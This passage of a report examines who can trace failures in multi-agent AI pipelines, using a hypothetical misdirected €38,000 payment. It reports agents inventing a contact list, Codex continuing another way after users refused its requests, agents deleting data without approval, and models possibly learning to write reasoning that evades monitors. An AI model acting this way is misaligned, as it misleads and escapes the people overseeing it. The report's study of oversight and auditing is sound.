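The mere existence of a record can mislead. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file named after it. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Part of the error spread through a shared folder, so an investigator who read only the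 agents' messages would have missed that part.

Later steps can't be relied on to correct such errors. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, and another in which later agents in a pipeline corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Both studies concern AI agents working together, so the figures do not apply to a registry and a connector, which are even less able to detect anything unusual.

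### Suppliers change things unannounced

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider of a hosted AI model can change the model, its safety policies or the servers it runs on while the API's address and version number stay the same. With an ordinary software library, the developer using it decides when to adopt a new version and can test it first.

Some of these changes are accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers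 had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the software discard the most probable next word, and it behaved differently depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic itself had difficulty seeing this. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, reported on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, that the company had identified the causes. If B's invoice reader had run on Sonnet 4 that August, neither B nor the manager could have told from a single misread invoice that the invoice had gone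 to the wrong server.

The model can also stay the same while the software around it changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. One lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers, which Anthropic announced in the product. Another added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered results by 3 percent on one evaluation that the company ran only afterwards. The third was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning in every later turn, so the agent continued working with less and less of a record of why it had acted as it did. The bug got past human and automated reviewers and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Supplier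 A's lost instruction is a similar failure, because the model works as before but is missing part of the text it needs.

Customers have few ways to check what they are getting. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents and APIs of nine model providers. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only five document a name that keeps a customer on one fixed version, and only two publish a central list of the versions their general names currently stand for. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the model behind it. None of the nine lets an outsider match an API response to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it, and none discloses in its responses how it routed the request. One person did the scoring, but the researchers looked for counterexamples wherever every provider scored zero.

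Researchers have developed statistical tests that reveal some changes from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send an API the letter "x" and request a single token (a word or part of one) in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore average each token's value over two sets of requests, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average those differences over all the tokens:

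S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two sets. They then shuffle the requests between the sets many times and recalculate S. If shuffling rarely produces a value as large as the original, the API has probably changed. The test can detect a single step of extra training, and checking one API every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints (an endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a model). It cannot tell a new model from new hardware, and two providers would not give details. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by using prompts whose answers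 change noticeably after even tiny changes to a model.

Providers may have a motive to hide a change of model, since they can answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. No single response can reveal this. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that looks for responses that would be unusual for the advertised model under any reasonable configuration. When a substitute handled 10 percent of requests, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by the tools they choose in prepared situations, and detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

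Because all of these tests need a batch of responses, they could show the manager's company that B's service had changed in September, or that B sometimes used a cheaper model, but not which model read this invoice. Only the company that routed the request could know that, if it kept a record.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, switches models openly. Anthropic said at launch that separate AI systems, called classifiers, would screen requests. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer any request they flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said that it would tell users about each switch, and that switches happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

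For an agent, however, the user who receives the notice may be another program. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connectors, so a document that no employee has opened can trigger a switch. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice appears and a label shows which model answered. API customers have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping along with the code 200, which normally means success, and carelessly written software might check only the code. If A had built its orchestrator on Fable 5, any notice would have gone to A's software, and the manager would still have read "Invoice paid".

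Fable 5 also launched with safeguards "not visible to the user", according to its system card, a document about the model's safety (quoted in Willison, 2026). For requests about developing frontier language models, these would make Fable 5 less effective rather than switch the user to another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After researchers and developers protested, it apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible. An accounts department would hardly ever send such a request, but a customer whose answers had got worse could have learned why only from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, not from the answers.

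### The agent's explanation is also generated text

The manager could ask the agent why it paid the wrong account, and it would answer from whatever was in its context at that moment. By then the context contains no hold instruction or score, so the agent would most likely say that the invoice was approved and under the limit, which could be entirely true without identifying A, C or D.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, but imperfect. Reid and colleagues consider it well established that written reasoning is not necessarily faithful, meaning that the model can follow a different strategy from the one its reasoning suggests. The coordination failures in the study they cite also include mismatches between reasoning and action. They still think the reasoning is one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's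 decisions. The model uses the text as a scratchpad, so what it writes can affect what it does next, and it cannot solve some tasks without writing certain things down. By that argument, reasoning should reveal most when the task is hard, and less when the task is as easy as paying an invoice.

OpenAI thinks that monitoring such text would have exposed the agents earlier in the Hugging Face incident, but the text also included a note that authorisation had arrived. That note may have accurately recorded what the agent was acting on, even though no person had given permission. An investigator therefore has to check both whether the text reflects what the agent acted on and whether it is true.

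Written reasoning may also become less useful. Reid and colleagues call it somewhat fortuitous that today's agents reason in language people can read, which they do because their models learned from human writing. Further training for performance could favour notation that is more efficient but harder to read. If developers also train models to satisfy whoever monitors the reasoning, the models may learn to write text that evades the monitor. A company that only uses an agent has little control over how the models are trained. The reasoning can also go missing. During the bug in Anthropic's coding agent, the model no longer had its earlier reasoning in context, so any account it gave of an early step would have been a reconstruction.

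In the misdirected payment, if the model's reasoning just before the transfer never mentioned a score, an engineer would have reason to check whether the model had received one. To be sure, the engineer would need the exact prompt that A's software sent to the model.

### What the manager could have found out

Some of the relevant facts were available before the manager approved anything, and others existed only inside a supplier's systems.

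| Fact | Could she have learned it beforehand? | Who could establish it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments depend on a registry, a connector and a scoring service | Yes, by asking for a list | A or her own engineers |
| The hold instruction is only a sentence in a prompt | Yes, by asking | A or her own engineers |
| The agent pays when no score arrives | Yes, by testing | A |
| The connector drops scores | By testing, if the fault already existed | D, or anyone with both D's and the scoring service's logs |
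| The payee's account is out of date | By calling the payee before the transfer | The payee, and C once it learns of the change |
| The summary in this run left out the hold instruction | Only that this can happen | A, if it kept the summary |
| A particular server or model version handled the request | At most, whether B promises a fixed version | Whoever routed the request, if records exist |

The questions near the top of the table are easy to ask, but the manager has to know to ask them. Someone who has never heard of compaction will not ask what it deletes. The supplier also has to answer, and Cobbe and colleagues describe large AI providers as typically offering take-it-or-leave-it contracts and no access to their systems.

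She would have learned more by testing than by asking. Her engineers could have submitted a small invoice with a name that did not match the account and checked whether the agent held it. If the connector was already broken, the agent would have paid, and they would have found the fault before it cost €38,000. But if D introduced the fault in a later update, the agent would have passed the test. A short test would also probably not have triggered compaction, so it would not have revealed the lost instruction.

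Nobody outside A could have known that this summary had dropped the instruction, and nobody outside the company that routed B's request could have known which server handled it. Even insiders cannot always tell, as Anthropic's engineers found in August 2025. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that even the owners of frontier models only weakly understand the new abilities and limitations that each revision brings. B might not have been able to tell the manager how its next model would read her invoices.

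## Does asking a person to approve each step solve the problem?

The finance manager could not have inspected the whole chain in advance, so her company might instead make the agent ask her before every step, as many coding agents do. She would then decide on each step as it came up, which her general approval did not let her do. But people approve many actions they never asked for, and even a careful reader can only catch a fault if the request shows some sign of it.

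### Three ways of asking

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission systems in August 2026. The experiment was preregistered, meaning its planned outcomes and exclusions were recorded before the data came in. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The day's stated goals required 11 of the 18 scripted actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

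One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
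|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned the last recruits to the rules group without randomising. Among the 94 participants assigned before then, the gap between the rules and approving every action was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

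The rules did so little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach there, but just ten of the 35 participants chose it. They could not have known that, and "ask" looks like the cautious option.

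The experiment cannot establish that writing rules makes people more permissive, although the last row of the table suggests it. The first two groups saw prompts for all seven overreaching actions, while the third group saw a prompt only where their own rule said "ask". The ten people who chose "never" for private information were presumably the most protective of it, and they had no chance to refuse a request to read their messages. Their absence would raise the approval rate even if writing rules had changed nobody's mind. It probably does not explain the whole gap, because the rate is still 60 percent if we count every action that a rule blocked as a refusal and every action that a rule allowed as an approval. But comparing that rate with the other groups' rates means comparing whole systems, which also differed in when people decided and how broad each decision was.

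Asking people to approve every action blocked the most overreach, but two-fifths of it still got through. Some of those approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. It is harder to explain why 12 of them let it read private messages, though they may have been less cautious because the messages were fictional. All three groups reported a high degree of control, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

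### Checking finished work

People might do better when they can examine a result instead of a request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

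Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often the wrong one. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges wrongly ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did. In five cases, a participant produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it.

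Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades that quickly. The overall detection rate does not generalise well either, since detection ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task.

Like code that passes its checks, the message "Invoice paid, €38,000" looks correct. The amount is right and the invoice is real, so the manager has no reason to try the one test that would expose the error. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that final approval alone does not establish meaningful responsibility, though whether such an approver deserves blame also depends on what she could have known.

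### What people do at work

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were, since they were describing their own behavior. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

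Refusing a request may also fail to prevent what the user objected to. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits that had led them to refuse.

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That is not alarming by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, however, so they are willing to disagree with it, at least about how to do the work.

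Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, but the effect is too large to dismiss for that reason.

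Users tend to approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rises to over 40 percent by their 750th session. They also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, up from 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving to monitoring. Monitoring makes sense for programming, where a developer can watch the work and undo a bad edit. It would not help with a payment, which takes one API call, and it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

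### Too many requests, or too little in them

Approval can fail because there are too many requests or because each request gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents both problems in a study of 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, lost or exposed files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). Public reports are not a representative sample, and most of these also involved a mistake by the model or a weakness in the harness, so they are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails.

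The first problem is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Fewer requests might fix this. The second problem is that a prompt may not show what a command would do, which would affect even an attentive expert who rarely received requests. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine although the script could do almost anything. In another case, Codex asked a user to approve a complicated set of shell commands. The prompt showed the commands in full but didn't explain that they would only replace one word in one file.

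Suppose the agent had asked the finance manager, "Pay €38,000 to supplier?" She could have checked that the company owed the money, that somebody had approved the invoice and that the amount was under her limit. All of that was true, so she would have said yes. The prompt contains no trace of the outdated account, the dropped score or the lost instruction. More detail would have helped, but only if it was the right detail:

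| Added to the prompt | What she could notice |
|---|---|
| "This payment cannot be undone" | None of the three faults |
| The account number | The outdated account, if she knows the current one |
| The date C last confirmed the account | That the entry is old, though it might still be correct |
| "Name check: no score received" | That a check failed, which is a reason to phone the payee |

Only the last line would have shown her that something had gone wrong. She would not have needed to know about the lost instruction, because her own decision to hold the payment would have replaced it.

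If the orchestrator's model writes the approval prompt, the prompt will probably omit the name check, just as the agent's later explanation would. Fixed code could instead print a warning wherever C or D returns no value.

### Asking only when it matters

One way to reduce the number of requests is to ask only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled tool calls through its API were irreversible, and at that rate a thousand requests would fall to eight. But Claude classified the calls, so the estimate may be wrong. Almost half of the calls also came from software engineering, and the rate may be different for other work. An agent that pays invoices, for example, ends every job with a transfer that is hard to recover, so the manager would still receive a request for each one.

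Someone also has to know which actions can't be undone. The deletion at PocketOS and the form that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted too early were both harder to undo than they looked, so a system that asked for approval only before irreversible actions might not have asked in either case.

None of these studies tested whether people judge better when they see only irreversible actions. In Yan's experiment, the model-review group saw ten prompts instead of 18, including the same seven overreaching actions, and blocked slightly less overreach than the group that saw all 18. This suggests that shorter lists may not help in general, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so a shorter list could still help over a full working day.

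Automated review has more evidence behind it. In the study of paid testers, Anthropic's checker, a separate model that examines actions before they run, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053). Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 percent of those with automated review involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. However, users chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation is unsafe but points out that the checker let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.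 He would rather find ways to run agents without access to anything they could use to cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The checker would probably not stop the misdirected payment. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic hides the tools' replies so that malicious text in them cannot influence its decision. Anthropic acknowledges that the checker therefore cannot determine whether an agent looked up an identifier or invented it. A payment checker with the same design would receive an approved invoice and a transfer within the limit, but not C's reply or any indication that the score was missing, so it would probably approve the payment for the same reasons as the manager.

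### Showing the effect

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent created, changed or deleted, even when the commands themselves are obscure. The agent also sees the effects of each command and can return to an earlier state. The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

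These are good results for files, which a computer can change provisionally. YoloFS cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so it requires the user's approval before sensitive reads. It also cannot recall a bank transfer, though a company can delay sending one. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it. Both ideas are sensible but untested in these studies. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is similar to the countdown. But a delay helps only if somebody discovers the fault in time, and the payee might not notice the missing €38,000 for weeks.

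Clear descriptions do not guarantee good decisions either. Yan's prompts described the assistant's proposed action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, but participants still approved at least 40 percent of the overreach.

### Looking after the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities people need to do it. They observe that rules on human oversight, such as those in the EU AI Act, barely address whether people can realistically keep it up. Their proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running work, and batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together. They draw on research into other kinds of automation and do not test these measures on people who supervise agents. The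 fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study is a reason to expect shorter sessions to help somewhat. But 17 percent is a poor result for people who had barely started, so tiredness can explain only a small part of the failure.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses several in a row could be given a break or retraining. Planted errors have already proved useful for measuring vigilance, since Anthropic's dangerous commands and the silent defects in the programming study were both planted. It is less clear whether they improve vigilance. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Practice may explain some or all of that improvement, and participants were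 about as confident as before. Planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use to rate staff, and reviewers may learn to look for the planted kind of error and overlook others.

The manager's company could test the approval step with a dummy invoice whose account number does not match the payee's name. If the prompt shows her only "Pay €38,000 to supplier?", she will approve it no matter how alert she is. In that case, the company should change the prompt before retraining her.

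## Can the failing step be identified afterwards from the logs?

When a bad payment goes through, someone has to work out from the trace what went wrong. Reading a long trace by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to automate this work, which they call automated failure attribution. A program takes the trace of a failed run and picks one component and one step as the cause of the failure. On the field's original test set, the best program as of late 2026 finds the exact step in about half of the runs. Programs usually do much better when researchers planted the error, and worse on long runs.

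### What counts as the failing step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) founded this line of research, and most later studies use their definition of a decisive error. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the system continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the target is the earliest:

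t* = min { t : the run succeeds once step t is corrected }

The program must also identify the component that acted at step t*. Researchers call this component the "responsible agent", but the term means only that it is recorded in the log as the actor at that step.

In the misdirected payment, the decisive error is C's outdated reply, because it is the only one of the three faults whose correction alone would have prevented the mistake. That answer depends on which steps count as candidates. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers only a model's own actions, which excludes C's reply because it came from a database. The earliest remaining action whose correction would have prevented the mistake is probably the orchestrator's request to pay, which belongs to A.

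In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead define the failing step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch an error but misses it, they attribute the failure to that component.

Under this definition, the answer for the misdirected payment depends on when compaction removed the hold instruction, assuming that the agent follows only the instructions in its context. If the instruction was removed before the registry lookup, nothing could stop the payment once C had replied, so the failing step is C's. If it was removed between the lookup and the name check, the failing step is A's summary. If it was removed after the name check, the failing step is D's reply, because the score was already missing while the agent still had the instruction. People who use different sensible definitions can therefore identify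 different companies, even when they agree on the facts.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, software had assembled the team of agents. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialised agents. The agents mostly had to find and combine information to answer questions with known answers.

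Experts labelled the decisive error in each run over three rounds and marked between 15 and 30 percent of their labels as uncertain. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that these labels rest on expert judgement, not on replaying the runs. Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, and the experts estimated that outcome.

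Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using a language model to find the failure. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowed the search to one half of the log. The best method for naming the component was right 53.5 percent of the time. A different method was best for naming the step, at 14.2 percent. For the automatically assembled teams, whose runs average only about nine steps, Liao and colleagues put the accuracy of guessing the step at random at 19.1 percent, which is higher than the step accuracy they list for any of the three methods.

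### Results in late 2026

Newer methods are designed to reconstruct how an error spread. Liao and colleagues start from the step where the failure becomes visible and work backwards through the steps that supplied its information. They note where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where it was corrected. They then keep at most four candidates and ask a model whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also maps which steps relied on which, and splits long runs into segments so that the model can read one segment in detail alongside summaries of the others.

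*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs. In one example, code correctly reports that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. An agent misreads this as Quincy and Honolulu, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. A map of dependencies would show that the agent relied on the code's output, but not that it misread it. Guo and colleagues therefore use a model to check whether each receiving agent used its source faithfully. Adding these checks to the map raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of runs where they tried it.

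Jin and colleagues run the trace through a language model, record the model's internal activations at each step, and train a small network to recognise the activations that accompany a decisive error. They do not ask a model to judge which step failed.

All four teams report results on Who&When. Where a team reported the two sets of runs separately, the table shows their average, weighted by size. The first row shows the 2025 method of reading the whole log at once, with figures from Liao and colleagues.

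| Researchers | Model | Component, all runs | Step, all runs | Step, Magentic-One runs | Step, automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | GPT-4o | 56.0% | 12.5% | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | not reported | 41.6% | 33.3% | 45.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Jev | 64.1% | 46.7% | 31.0% | 54.0% |
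| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | not reported | not reported |

The method matters, since Liao and colleagues more than tripled step accuracy with the same model. The Magentic-One runs, which can be up to 130 steps long, remain difficult. The three teams that report separate results for these runs find the failing step in only about a third of them.

A recent model may do about as well without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several models to find the failing step. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4 percent of the runs by automatically assembled teams, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3 percent of the Magentic-One runs. Judging by the percentages, these tests seem to have used only 63 and 28 runs, respectively, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the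 table. With 28 runs, one more correct answer adds over three points.

The same study found that models may contain more information about the failure than is in their answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. On the automatically assembled teams, the classifier picked the right step in 47.6 percent of runs, compared with at most 14.3 percent for the model's own answers. But the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what these annotators tend to label.

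### Planted errors are easier to find

Results look much better on Who&When Pro, a newer dataset in which researchers inject an error into a run. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3 percent of 300 text runs, and Jin and colleagues in 91.4 percent of a different 1,251. Jin and colleagues had trained their network on other runs from the same dataset, which probably helped.

Most of the difference comes from the data. When Guo and colleagues gave Jev complete logs and asked for the decisive step, without using their own method, Jev was right in 24.1 percent of the original Magentic-One runs and 78.7 percent of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro. The planted errors may be easier to spot because the rest of the run is sound. Guo and colleagues' full method also did worse on longer runs, finding the step in 78.8 percent of the Who&When Pro runs with four to seven agent steps and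 56.1 percent of those with more.

The dataset also contained information that gave away most of the planted errors. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the orchestrator's instructions, and in 636 of the 811 runs the planted error was the only event that did not match its ledger entry. Guo and colleagues removed this information before testing, because a program could otherwise have scored well just by comparing events with their ledger entries.

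The older dataset is a better guide to the misdirected payment because its errors were not planted, but it is still not a close match. Its systems consist mostly of AI agents working on the same question, with nobody's money at stake. One team of researchers can also run each system in full, whereas the payment depended on services from several companies.

### What missing inputs cost

An investigator can often see what a component produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using TraceElephant, a dataset of the 220 failures among 380 recorded runs of three agent systems. Their software intercepted every request to a model and every reply, so each trace contains the exact text the model received at each step. The traces also describe the system's design and how its parts were configured.

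They then asked an AI agent to find the failing step and repeated the test with parts of the trace removed. In every case, the investigating agent had access to the correct outcome.

| What the investigator could read | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and system description | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs and outputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

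Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve step accuracy by up to 76 percent in relative terms, from 17 to 30 percent. This is the combined effect of including the inputs and the system description. Removing only the inputs lowers step accuracy by 11 points and component accuracy by 10.

Who&When has the same gap because it records only outputs. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21 percent of its failures cannot be reliably attributed from such logs. Adding a model's written reasoning to the log does not fill the gap, because the log can still omit the instructions and history the model was given. If A's log contained only outputs, it would show the request to pay €38,000 but not that the hold instruction was no longer in the prompt. An investigator could easily and mistakenly conclude that the model had ignored the instruction.

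This is the most direct measurement of how much poor visibility hinders finding the failing step, but the effect is probably different in a dispute between companies. The researchers removed the same kind of information from every step, whereas the finance manager's company might get complete records from A and nothing from D. That could be better or worse than losing the inputs at every step, depending on whether the decisive evidence is at D.

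Even when it could see everything, the investigating agent named the wrong step in seven out of ten runs. It had particular trouble with early errors in Magentic-One, finding 8 percent of errors in the first third of a run, compared with 19 percent in the middle third and 52 percent in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake may only become visible after later steps fail, while a late one tends to leave a clear contradiction nearby. C's outdated account number is an early mistake of this kind, because nothing looks wrong until the payee asks for its money.

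Having only one agent doesn't make the failing step much easier to find. One of the three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent with separate parts for planning and using tools. The investigator found the failing step in 29.6 percent of its runs, compared with 30.6 and 30.8 percent for the two multi-agent systems. It identified the right part in 63.6 percent of SWE-Agent's runs. So even when it's clear which agent made the payment, it may still be hard to tell which part of that agent failed.

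There is little sign of rapid progress on TraceElephant. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 26.4 percent on its Magentic-One runs for an investigator that did not know the correct answer. In October, Jin and colleagues reached 27.0 percent on those runs. On the runs of the other multi-agent system, Captain-Agent, the score rose more, from 24.7 to 35.7 percent.

### Running the chain again

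Engineers often diagnose a fault by running the program again, changing one thing and seeing whether the failure goes away. Chen and colleagues made this possible by keeping a working copy of the system with each trace. The investigator first listed suspicious steps, then restarted the run at those points to test the effect of changes. Although the researchers could rerun every part of the system, step accuracy rose only modestly, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, and component accuracy barely changed.

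An agent's failure is difficult to reproduce because models generate text partly at random. Jin and colleagues note that the same system can produce substantially different traces for the same task. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, an agent deleted messages without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction. At that rate, someone who reran the session once would have a 70 percent chance of missing the failure, and someone who reran it five times would still have about a one in six chance of missing it (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

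The outside services may also have changed. If C has corrected its registry since the payment, the rerun will succeed without revealing the original error. D may have updated its connector, or B's provider may have replaced the model without changing its name. Calling E's API again would send another €38,000, so the engineer needs a test version, which may behave differently. If A kept the services' replies, the engineer can avoid most of these problems by feeding them back to the orchestrator. But this tests only A's software, so it cannot show why D's connector dropped the score.

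Randomness also complicates the definition of a decisive error, which assumes we can say what would have happened had the error been corrected. Suppose compaction comes after the name check and keeps the hold instruction in some reruns but loses it in others. Repairing the connector would then stop the payment in some reruns but not others, so whether D's fault was decisive depends on which rerun the engineer gets.

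A fairer test would repeat the run many times with and without the repair and compare the failure rates. This could show D's contribution even though the connector made no difference in the recorded run. Some attribution methods rely on repeated runs, but Liao and colleagues describe the computation required as substantial. For a company trying to recover €38,000, the larger obstacle would probably be getting C, D and E to take part.

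### When experts disagree

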